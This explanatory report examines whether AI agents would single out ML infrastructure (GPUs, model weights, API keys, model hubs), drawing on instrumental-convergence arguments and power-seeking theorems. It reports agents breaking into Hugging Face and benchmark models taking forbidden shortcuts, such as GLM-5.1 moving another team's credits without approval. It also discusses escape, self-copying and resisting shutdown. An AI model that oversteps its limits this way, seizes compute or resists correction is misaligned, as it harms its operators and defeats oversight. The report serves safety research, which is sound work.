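# Why ML infrastructure may be an especially attractive target for goal-driven AI agents

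## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Machine learning (ML) infrastructure is what people use to train, store and run AI models: computer chips, the files that hold trained models, the credentials that give access to them, and the online platforms that host them. Some people who work on AI safety predict that AI agents pursuing open-ended goals would seek out this infrastructure over other resources, such as money or ordinary data, but others doubt it.

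MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of the company Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist at OpenAI, warned that the next agents to escape human control will try to seize a "neocloud" and use its hardware to multiply. A neocloud is a smaller company that rents out AI chips. Such warnings concerned a hypothetical event until July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models trying to solve the test.

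The choice of resource matters because an AI agent is itself a model running on chips. An agent that gained a rack of servers might keep running after its operators had stopped paying for it, start more copies of itself, or retrain models, perhaps including the one it runs on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a system's ability to create or maintain copies or variants of itself, and lists it among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking in AI models, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside set limits and humans can no longer reliably correct them or shut them down.

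*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that more computing power raises both the probability and the severity of losing control of an AI agent. The probability rises because an agent needs strong abilities in areas such as cyberattack and deception to free itself, and the severity rises because some abilities, such as controlling robots, increase the damage a rogue system could do. The argument is based on reasoning rather than measurement, and much of it concerns the compute that companies use to develop agents. Extending it to compute that an agent takes for itself requires assuming that the agent could turn extra chips into extra ability.

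### The four assets

*Compute* is processing capacity, here mostly GPUs (graphics processing units) and similar chips. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests AI agents on simulated office tasks, one of which involves an ordinary use of compute. The agent has to submit a training job to a shared pool of GPUs before a deadline, using the account and quota it has been given.

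*Model weights* are the file of learned numbers that is enough to run a model on suitable hardware and software. In another task from the same set, the agent has to rescue a training run that a cost-control system is about to end. The approved way to do this includes saving or exporting the weights to preserve the work done so far.

An *API key* is a secret string that lets its holder use a service on someone's account. A shop might put one in its customer-service software, which then sends each customer's question to an AI company's model, and the company charges the shop. API keys, like passwords, are a kind of credential.

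*Hosting platforms* include cloud services and model hubs. A model hub is a platform where people publish, store and often run models and datasets. Hugging Face is the best-known example. A student who needs a translation model can download one from a hub instead of training their own.

These assets are useful in different ways. Weights can't be run without chips. Chips can run any model that is free to download, but an agent built on a company's closed model could copy itself onto them only if it also had that model's weights. A key lets its holder use a model without having the weights, but only until the account's owner cancels it. A hub provides both weights and computing capacity.

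All four are also common in legitimate AI work, so an agent that works with them has not necessarily done anything of interest. In the GPU task, an agent that uses its assigned account is doing the task as intended. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues were watching for agents that took a shortcut by submitting the job under a more privileged account they had not been assigned.

### Agents, goals and tendencies

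A *goal-driven agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps, using tools, to bring about an outcome. Here, "goal" means the outcome the system's behaviour works towards, whether or not the system wants that outcome. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that their tests record what models do and don't identify any hidden goals the models may have.

An *open-ended goal*, such as "earn as much as possible", is one that an agent can always advance further with more resources. A *bounded goal* can be completed, and more resources add nothing after that. "Pay this invoice" is an example. A *blocked task* is a task with a bounded goal that the agent cannot complete by the permitted means, as when the invoice is due today and the only authorised account is empty.

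An *instrumental goal* is something an agent seeks because it helps to achieve something else. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), argues that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain instrumental goals because achieving them would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. The reasoning behind self-preservation is the simplest, since an agent that no longer exists cannot work towards anything. The EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* calls the overlap "hypothesised", which seems the right word. It gives a shorter list than Bostrom's,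 and neither list mentions GPUs.

For testing, the definition must also specify that nobody asked for the behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used an AI model to score other models' answers from 0 to 1, and told it to look for intermediate goals that served the assigned goal but that the user had not explicitly requested. An agent that rents ten servers because it was instructed to would score 0.

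A *capability* is what a model can do, and a *propensity* is what it tends to do without being told to. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), capability refers to behavior under ideal conditions, and propensity refers to behavior in real use, with ordinary prompts and safety mechanisms in place. One example of a propensity is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. According to *SysAdmin*, loss of control requires a system that is both able and inclined to take control.

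People often confuse what a model can do with what it would choose to do. As Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out, earlier benchmarks had already shown that leading models can copy weights out of a system, acquire resources and set up compute when a prompt or the surrounding software directs them to. Those results don't show whether a model would choose to do any of this when it has an ordinary alternative and has been told not to.

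### Three claims inside the prediction

Sutskever's warning is short, and it still contains three separate claims:

1. Agents would take resources that nobody had told them to take.
2. They would prefer ML infrastructure to other resources.
3. They could reach that infrastructure and make use of it.

Evidence for one of these may be useless for another. Suppose an agent runs short of cloud credits and moves some from another team without approval, which is the forbidden shortcut in one of the *Instrumental Choices* tasks. That is unrequested taking, but it is very weak evidence of preference, because the task lacked credits and nothing else on offer would have met that need. *Preferential seeking* means choosing ML infrastructure over other useful resources and beyond what the present task requires. To show it, an observer would want to see an agent choose compute when money and data were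 also within reach and its work did not call for compute, but few real situations offer such a clear test.

The claim about reach and use concerns agents' capability and the state of other people's defences. It also has two separate parts, because an agent that gets into a system may not be able to keep running there undisturbed. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts rogue behaviour into four types. As of October 2026, Sourbut counts breaking into systems and breaking out of containment as having already happened, and treats full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. By that account, agents have shown that they can get into systems, but not that they can keep using them.

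### A worked example

How much an agent gains by taking extra resources depends heavily on the kind of goal it has. In an invented example, an agent has one machine, which yields 10 units of whatever it is producing. It could take a second machine without permission, and the two together would yield 20. If it does, someone catches it with probability *p*, which leaves it with nothing.

If the goal is open-ended ("produce as many units as possible"), an agent that leaves the second machine alone produces 10 units for certain, and one that takes it produces 20(1 − *p*) on average. Taking the machine therefore produces more on average when 20(1 − *p*) is greater than 10, which means when *p* is below one half.

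If the agent instead has a bounded goal of 10 units, one machine is enough to finish, so the agent is certain to succeed if it leaves the second alone. Taking the second machine lowers the chance of success to 1 − *p* and has no benefit, so the agent is better off not taking it, however small the risk.

In the final case, the goal is 15 units and the rule against taking the second machine still applies. The task is blocked, meaning the agent is certain to fail if it uses only permitted means. Taking the machine raises its chance of success from zero to 1 − *p*.

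| Chance of being caught (*p*) | Open-ended goal: average units if it takes the machine / leaves it | Goal of 10 units: chance of success if it takes / leaves | Goal of 15 units (blocked): chance of success if it takes / leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 / 10 | 0.9 / 1 | 0.9 / 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 10 | 0.5 / 1 | 0.5 / 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 / 10 | 0.1 / 1 | 0.1 / 0 |

In the bottom row, where the chance of being caught is 90%, the agent that wants as many units as possible leaves the second machine alone, but the agent that wants only 15 units takes it, because it has no chance of success otherwise. Even if the second machine helps only with probability *q*, taking it gives that agent a *q*(1 − *p*) chance of success, which is still greater than zero.

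So a blocked task can make an agent with a modest, bounded goal look as if it wants ever more resources. Anyone who saw only the moment of taking could not distinguish it from an agent with an open-ended goal, but the two would behave differently later or in other circumstances. The agent on the blocked task has no use for a third machine and would stop at 15 units. If its task had lacked a password or a document instead, it would have gone after that and ignored the machine. The *task-need explanation* is the view that agents take whatever their unfinished task seems to lack, from wherever they can reach it. It competes with the view that agents have a lasting desire for compute, whatever their task.

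The example leaves out the possibility that the agent is averse to rule-breaking itself. Let *c* be the strength of that aversion, on a scale where completing the task has a value of 1. The agent on the blocked task then takes the machine only if *q*(1 − *p*) is greater than *c*, so it never does if *c* is 1 or more.

Real models behave at least roughly like this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through seven tasks, each with an approved route and a forbidden shortcut, and varied the conditions one at a time. Blocking the approved route raised the rate of shortcut-taking by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, the largest effect of any change. The models typically tried the approved route first and took the shortcut only after that route stalled or failed. The 15.7-point figure is an average over all seven tasks, and several of the shortcuts, such as tampering with shutdown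 controls, did not involve taking resources. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the general logic than for any claim specific to compute.

Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This result is expected even if the models care about stakes, because the high-stakes tasks left the approved route open. If honest work is already certain to succeed, making success ten times as valuable multiplies the value of both options by ten and does not change which is worth more. High stakes might have an effect when the approved route is blocked, but the benchmark did not include that combination.

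Models also seem to differ in how reluctant they are to break a rule. In the blocked version of the cloud-credits task, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 500 credits short and transferred them from another team's budget, reasoning that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, facing the same block, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

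A small follow-up tested two of Google's Gemini models on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. A reminder to report obstacles cut that to 4 of 18, which looks like a higher *c* in the terms of the example. Giving the models an approved way to record the obstacle, and counting that as completing the task, also cut it to 4 of 18. This change works differently because it gives the agent a permitted way to finish, so the task is no longer blocked.

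## The case that AI agents would single out ML infrastructure

The prediction about ML infrastructure is that AI agents would seek compute even when their work doesn't call for it, which goes further than predicting that a blocked agent would take what its task lacks. It grew out of a general argument about goals and resources that Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom set out between 2007 and 2012, years before there were language-model agents to test. Applying that argument to GPUs and API keys takes further steps, which depend on how people build and run AI models today.

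### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain "drives". These are tendencies that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. They include drives to improve oneself, to protect oneself, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

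Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk Omohundro gave in March 2008, predicts that unless its designers are very careful, such a robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and try to steal resources. Omohundro argues that nobody has to program these behaviors, because they follow from the talk's definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it.

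A robot whose goal is to play chess has a reason to protect itself. It can't play without power, so letting someone cut the power is one of the worst actions available to it, measured by its own goal. Omohundro (2016) reduced this argument to a single if-then sentence in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. The argument applies even to a robot with no fear of death, provided that its goal extends past the moment of shutdown, it has some grasp of what shutdown would mean for that goal, and nothing in the goal counts against resisting.

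The case for self-improvement is that its benefits last. If the robot finds a better way to search through chess positions, it does the work once and plays better in every later game. A botched change could spoil every later game too, so Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely and clarify their goals before altering anything. He also doubted that engineers could prevent self-improvement. A system locked out of its own code would treat that as a problem to solve, and a system with a built-in aversion to editing itself might build a second one to do the improved computation. This argument assumes that the system can alter itself or build a successor, and that it can tell whether the new version will still pursue the same goal.

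The 2008 talk lists basic physical resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Omohundro's later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), explicitly names compute. The chess robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore develops subgoals of getting more of both, which give it reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It also has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from using them in the meantime. The passage clearly supports the claim that agents would seek compute, but it treats money as a similar subgoal and doesn't suggest that the robot would prefer one to the other.

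Behind these arguments is an assumption about consistency. Omohundro takes from economics the expected utility theorem, which concerns agents that give each possible outcome a score, called its utility, and choose the action with the highest average score. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *o*, that average is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*),

where P is the probability of the outcome given the action. According to the theorem, an agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximising some such average leaves itself open to exploitation. The talk's example is a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could drive in circles for ever without ending up any better off. A system able to inspect itself would have reason to repair flaws like that, so Omohundro expected self-improving systems to become more and more like the rational agents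 of economics. That is a claim about where self-improvement leads. A language model that has never rebuilt itself may be a long way from there.

The resource argument has a weak form and a strong one. Let V(*r*) be the best average result an agent can achieve with resources *r*. The weak form is that V never falls as *r* grows, because the agent can always leave a surplus idle. This holds for almost any goal, including winning at chess. The strong form is that the agent will acquire more resources. That requires the increase in V to outweigh the effort, risk or rule-breaking involved in getting them, and how fast V rises depends on the goal.

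### Bostrom's more cautious version

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) credits Omohundro with pioneering the idea but finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. On this reading, an agent that took GPUs would do so for instrumental reasons, without craving them.

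The paper pairs instrumental convergence with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If so, knowing that an agent is intelligent reveals little about its final goal. Under instrumental convergence, however, observers who don't know that goal may still be able to predict some of what the agent will seek along the way.

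Bostrom's account of self-preservation differs from Omohundro's when applied to software. An agent that can make exact copies of itself has little reason to protect any particular machine, but it has reason to make sure that something with its goal carries on somewhere. A chess robot bolted to a table would try to stay plugged in, whereas a program might do better to have a second copy in another building. Omohundro similarly wrote in his 2013 restatement that losing one copy is less of a catastrophe when many are running in different places.

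Bostrom's nearest equivalent to self-improvement is cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, so many agents would have a reason to become more intelligent. But an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Bostrom also mentions the sea squirt as an exception, because it digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. The incentive is strongest for an agent with a fairly unbounded goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

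Bostrom rejects the suggestion that a superintelligence without competitors would be content with enough computing power to run its own mind. More compute would let it run faster and for longer, and more physical resources would let it build backups and defences. Even an agent with a goal as small as making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources. After making them, it could use extra resources to check that there really were 32, then check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and getting the resources didn't require giving up anything it valued.

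This complicates the earlier example, in which an agent with a goal of 10 units had no use for a second machine because one machine made success certain. If the agent is instead only 99.9% sure of success, a second machine could remove the remaining doubt. But if the agent has a chance *p* of being caught taking it, and being caught means failing, its chance of success becomes 1 − *p*. The second machine is then worth taking only if *p* is below 0.1%. Bostrom's point therefore holds when taking resources carries almost no risk of being caught. In a data centre with working alarms, an agent with a small, finishable goal would still do better not to take extra resources.

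Bostrom adds that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that lack an easy way to get them or to turn them into something useful, or for agents that face competitors of similar strength. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues limit their thesis to "instrumentally rational agents" and to what those agents are likely to do by default.

### Why compute is unlike other resources for a program

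Omohundro and Bostrom were not writing about today's language models. The closest published link between their work and these models is *How to Count AIs* (2026), by two law professors and a philosopher, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. They start from instrumental convergence and argue that compute is special among an AI agent's resources because the agent cannot run without it. They compare compute to food, which people need to do anything. But extra food doesn't make a person smarter, whereas an AI agent with more compute can run more copies of itself, with more reasoning steps and more memory.

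They want the law to let AI agents hold property through a special kind of corporation, so that courts can take the property away when the agents misbehave. The proposal works only if agents depend on resources. They defend that point at length for this reason, rather than to raise the alarm about stolen GPUs.

The part of the case specific to AI comes from combining the three arguments, although none of these authors draws the conclusion in quite this form. People need mostly different things for each purpose, such as food to survive, education to improve themselves and money to build wealth. For a software agent these needs largely overlap, because spare compute serves all three. The agent could use it to keep running if the operators shut down the original, to reason for longer or retrain a model, and to pursue whatever its goal happens to be. Each of Omohundro's three drives would therefore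 give an agent a separate reason to want spare compute.

The inference assumes that extra compute brings the agent closer to its goal, which is truer of some goals than of others. Twice the hardware lets a chess program search more positions, but more GPUs don't help an agent that is waiting for a supplier to answer an email. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle," a system shifts resources among its parts until an additional unit would do equal good in each. This report extends the principle to acquiring resources, which implies that an agent would seek compute only until the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

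An agent could in principle run a very large number of copies of itself. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, points out that once it becomes possible to create one digital mind there will be enough compute to create many, partly because people could redirect the compute they had used for training. But copies help an agent only if they work towards the same end. Arbel and colleagues imagine an instance of Anthropic's model Claude whose aim is for users to get help, whoever provides it. That instance could trust an exact copy with its resources, but if its aim were to be the one who helps, the same copy would be a rival. Prompts can also give two instances of one model different goals, for example when a user asks the first for a flight to Istanbul and the second for a flight to Copenhagen.

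This argument also assumes that current models pursue goals with some persistence. Arbel and colleagues think that training encourages it. Developers give models many problems with checkable answers and reward the correct ones, and the models learn to abandon failed approaches and try again. Models that get a lot of this training, they write, "seem to internalize goal-pursuit itself". That claim is tentative, and persistence on a maths problem is narrower than a lasting interest in resources.

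### Why large models need data-centre hardware

Every phone and laptop provides compute, so the argument so far doesn't explain why an agent would look to data centres in particular. The reason is the size of the models. A model consists mainly of parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, and the memory it takes to hold them is roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

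Storing 27 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, a common level of precision, takes 54 GB, which fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. A trillion parameters need about 2,000 GB, which would fill 25 such GPUs, not counting working memory. Engineers can store the parameters less precisely, with some loss of quality, and half a byte each is feasible. Training takes much more memory than running, because the computer must also track how each parameter is changing. A standard training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter.

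| Model size | Running at 2 bytes per parameter | Running at half a byte | Training at about 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB (1 GPU) | 13.5 GB (1 GPU) | 432 GB (6 GPUs) |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB (25 GPUs) | 500 GB (7 GPUs) | 16,000 GB (200 GPUs) |

These are minimums for 80 GB GPUs, with no allowance for working memory. GPUs with more memory would bring the counts down.

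An ordinary computer could store the trillion-parameter file on a large disk, but running the model from there would be far too slow. In the simplest designs, a model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A disk that reads 5 GB a second would take 400 seconds to read the 2,000 GB file once. If 25 GPUs each held 80 GB of it in their own memory and read it at 2,000 GB a second, all at the same time, they would finish in 0.04 seconds. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which reduces the amount of data read but not the storage needed.

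Extra copies need less memory than the table might suggest, because several conversations can share one loaded set of weights. The 27-billion-parameter model leaves 26 GB free on its GPU. If each running agent needed 2 GB of working memory (an invented figure), 13 could run on it at once. A modest amount of data-centre hardware could therefore support a fair number of agents, provided the model was small enough to fit.

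This step assumes that the agent runs on a large model and must host that model itself, neither of which is certain. At half a byte per parameter, the smaller model would fit on a good gaming graphics card, so an agent built on it could run on ordinary computers. Many agents don't host a model at all, because they use one over the internet.

### What each asset offers, and what it lacks

Of the four assets, compute comes closest to being useful on its own. An agent built on a freely available model could quite easily set itself up again on new hardware. Without the weights, an agent built on a closed model could only run a different model there, which might serve its goal but would be more like a successor than a copy.

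Model weights are useless on their own, and Arbel and colleagues compare copied weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube. Weights matter most to an agent whose developer keeps the model private, because the agent has no legitimate way to obtain them, whereas an agent that runs on a freely downloadable model has no reason to take them. An agent would also have to alter the weights to retrain the model it runs on, so if that model is closed, it would need them for that kind of self-improvement as well as for copying.

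Having both the weights and the chips might still not be enough for an agent to survive. Arbel and colleagues think it uncertain whether copying a model's weights preserves the agent, since its memories, working context and access to resources may be just as essential. For example, two customer-service agents and a coding assistant can all run on the same set of weights. To move any of them elsewhere, someone would have to copy its notes and instructions as well as the weights.

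API keys appeal to a different kind of agent. Many agents are fairly small programs that send text to a model on a company's servers and act on the reply. Such an agent can run on a laptop, because the heavy computing happens elsewhere, but it needs a working key to keep going. With a key to someone else's account, it could keep running, make more copies of itself and perhaps consult a more capable model, all without any GPUs of its own. But it would not possess the model. The company that runs the model can see the requests and refuse them, and the account holder will eventually see the bill. Arbel and colleagues describe how organisations limit what a digital access token permits and how long it lasts, and can revoke one employee's token without affecting anyone else's. An agent that depended on a single key could therefore easily lose access.

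Some credentials give access to cloud accounts, and each is worth as much as the compute its account can rent. A credential has no value apart from what it gives access to.

A model hub would give an agent weights, datasets and machines in one place. But a hub hosts models that people have chosen to upload, and a company that keeps its best model private is unlikely to have put the weights on a public hub. An agent built on a closed model would therefore find many other models there, but probably not its own. If it ran on the hub, the platform's staff could also delete its files and stop its programs.

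For a durable escape, a large, closed model would need its weights, enough suitable chips and some way of keeping access to them. An agent with only one of these assets may therefore have gained very little, and it has a reason to seek the others, which is perhaps the best argument for treating the four as a single class.

None of this shows that agents would target ML infrastructure first. The EA Forum's *Summary* of an argument about existential risk from power-seeking AI lists money and computing resources together among the things a misaligned system might try to accumulate. It also mentions unauthorised backup copies, automated factories and critical infrastructure. Money can buy compute, and control of a factory might serve some goals better than either. To single out ML infrastructure, an agent would need a reason to find it easier to get or use than these other resources.

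### The argument from familiarity

One possible reason AI agents would single out ML infrastructure is that they know it well. Developers train language models on large amounts of code, including code for training and running other models, and many agents then work where such code runs. The simulated offices that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built for their tests give an idea of what these environments contain: files, tools, policies, logs, local services and runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for operating a system. An agent that manages training runs can reach GPUs, weights and credentials with a few commands.

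This argument adds to Omohundro's and Bostrom's, and it fits two of Bostrom's points. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what would be instrumentally useful to them. Detailed knowledge of one field could have the same effect within that field, so an agent of ordinary ability might see how it could use a spare GPU but not how it could use a shipping company. Bostrom's caveat about agents that cannot easily turn resources into something useful also applies less to ML infrastructure, because a rack of GPUs with the right software installed is ready for a language model to use, while a copper mine would take many more steps to become useful to it.

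In terms of V(*r*), familiarity mainly reduces the effort of using the compute and makes little difference to how useful it would be. This favours ML infrastructure over other resources only if the agent knows it better and is closer to it. The first condition is doubtful, because language models are also trained on a great deal of text about banking and ordinary web servers. The second depends on the agent's job. An agent in a research laboratory may have a GPU cluster at hand, while for one in an accounts department the nearest useful resource is probably the payments system.

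## Whether the general argument supports so specific a prediction

Omohundro and Bostrom made their argument in prose. Other researchers have since expressed parts of it mathematically, which makes the assumptions explicit and shows that the argument mostly doesn't favour one kind of resource over another. Under certain conditions, the theorems support a general tendency to gather resources or keep options open, but predicting that an agent will seek GPUs and API keys also requires facts about the world that the theorems don't include.

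### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a universe of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among them. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and some actions yield more resources. The agent's goal gives each region's final state a score, and the agent always picks the plan with the highest total score.

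The theorems concern what the agent does in a region whose state doesn't affect its score. They rely on a "cheap lunch", a plan for such a region that returns all the resources the agent puts in and yields extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than was used to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The same is true when the agent places some value on the region, if the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

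A small case adapted from the "Bit Universe" shows the trade-off. Burning a bit destroys it and gives the agent one unit of energy, which can turn a 0 into a 1. The agent scores a point for every 1 in region A, which starts with three 0s. If it uses only region A, it can burn one 0 to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns the three bits in a neighbouring region H instead, it can turn all of A's bits into 1s and score 3. An agent that places no value on H will therefore burn all of H's bits.

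Now suppose H's three bits are all 1s, each worth *w* points to the agent. The agent burns all three if *w* is below one half, only one if *w* is between one half and 1, and none if *w* is above 1, so how much it takes depends on how much it values what is already there.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the agent's designers would presumably choose *w* and set it high. The same theorems would then imply that the agent moves resources into H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer a possible answer, which is that human preferences are too complicated for designers to capture so easily. Thorstad replies that this may be true, but that the theorems don't support it. Their answer seems even weaker for ML infrastructure, because "leave other people's servers alone" is a much simpler instruction than "respect human values", although models do sometimes break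 simple instructions.

This model is also hard to apply to compute. Its "resources" can be anything that makes more actions possible, including energy, matter and technology. Computing power has no special place among them, because the agent finds the best plan without having to work it out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes the agent more or less omniscient, and they leave the incentive to acquire computing power for future work on agents with limited reasoning. The main reason to expect a program to want extra compute is that thinking uses it up, but the agent in this model can plan without using any.

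### Power as an average over many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a different model, the Markov decision process, which is standard in reinforcement learning research. The model has a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to the next state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits. A reward that comes *t* steps later is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The optimal value V\*(*s*) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* can expect to collect.

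That value depends on the reward function, which stands for the agent's goal. To get a measure that doesn't depend on any particular goal, Turner and colleagues average over many of them:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

Here E is the average over reward functions, and R(*s*) is the reward for the agent's current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control it. The factor in front turns the total into roughly a reward per step. A state has high power in this sense if an agent there could do well at many different goals, so being locked in a cell is a low-power state.

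The simplest example has three final states. From the start, the agent can go left to state A, or right to a junction that leads to B or C. Once it reaches a final state it stays there forever, so a patient agent cares only about which one it ends up in. Suppose the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best outcome lies to the right with probability 2/3. With *n* final states on the right, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% when *n* is nine.

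If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A is worth 1/2 on average and the better of B and C is worth 2/3. These averages are also the power of A and of the junction.

Turner and colleagues' theorems don't require independent draws. They start from any reward function, say 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and cover every way of rearranging those numbers among the states. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any arrangement that favours going left into one that favours going right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left. This holds only if the right-hand branch contains a copy of the left-hand one, meaning that relabelling the states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right.

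They acknowledge that few environments meet this condition exactly. A looser version holds for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, because only the places where such an agent could settle affect that average. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so the optimal policy avoids it for most arrangements of the rewards.

That result is about shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Later theorems extend beyond optimal agents to some that settle for a good-enough result, as long as changing the agent's goal reliably redirects its behavior.

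Even within the model, the action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This is like choosing between a railway junction with trains to three towns and a direct road to two of them. A traveller bound for either town on the road has no reason to go to the junction. A GPU cluster could be a similar detour for an agent whose job doesn't need one.

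### Which asset offers more options?

"Left" and "right" in the three-state example don't stand for any particular assets. If left means taking GPUs and right means taking money, then most goals favour money, but swapping the labels reverses the conclusion. A prediction about real assets requires working out what each one makes possible.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replaces the states and rewards with a decision tree that ends in a set of possible outcomes. At each point in the tree, the agent has a range of strategies, each of which gives some probability to every outcome. One position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other allows and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is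 practically certain to choose it.

By this standard, money might rank above compute. If an agent could exchange money for compute instantly and without loss, money would allow everything that compute allows, and more. Real agents face identity checks, fees and delays, and may be unable to rent a server without a person's help. Each asset then allows something that the other doesn't, so the standard ranks neither above the other. Tarsney lists money, energy and compute together as examples of all-purpose resources, and calls their link to the theorem "a bit more tenuous" because it assumes that such resources help with any goal.

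Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof relies on an example, shown here with four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

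| Agent's goal | Expected value of ruling one outcome out | Expected value of making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily satisfied agent does better with protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to satisfy does better with help reaching the one good outcome. Real resources may differ similarly. A backup copy in another building mainly protects against disaster, but a large training cluster might serve an ambitious goal better. Choosing between them requires some knowledge of the goal.

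The number of options an agent has also depends on how finely they are described. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If agents would actually behave this way, engineers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see being in Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

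The same trick works on ML infrastructure, because a single GPU's memory can hold an astronomical number of patterns. Counting each pattern as a separate outcome would make seizing the GPU look extremely attractive. One possible fix is to count only the features that a goal might plausibly concern, such as how many paperclips exist. This removes the absurd cases, but it relies on the modeller's judgement about what agents care about, and the theorems were meant to work without that judgement.

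One of Turner and colleagues' results does favour compute, at least for some agents. Their standard measure of power assumes that the agent can find the best policy, however obscure. In an appendix they consider an agent that can't. It can go to either of two states. The first offers two outcomes, both easy to find. The second offers three, but two of them each require a specific action from an astronomical number of options. The second state has more power by the standard measure, but an agent that hasn't found those two actions can reach only one outcome there, so the first state is more useful to it. This gives some formal support to the argument from familiarity, though it applies equally to anything else the agent knows how to use.

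### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Bostrom argued that because resources are useful, many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire would help most people with their plans, but few try to become one because the attempt takes years and usually fails. Gallow also gives the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to collect resources would delay the delivery.

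Bostrom's argument depends on certain things "promoting" an agent's goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that it therefore needs an account of what promoting a goal means.

Gallow asks what an ideally rational agent would pursue if its desires were picked at random, without favouring any outcome. In a one-off choice between any two actions, such as stealing a server or leaving it alone, this agent is equally likely to prefer either.

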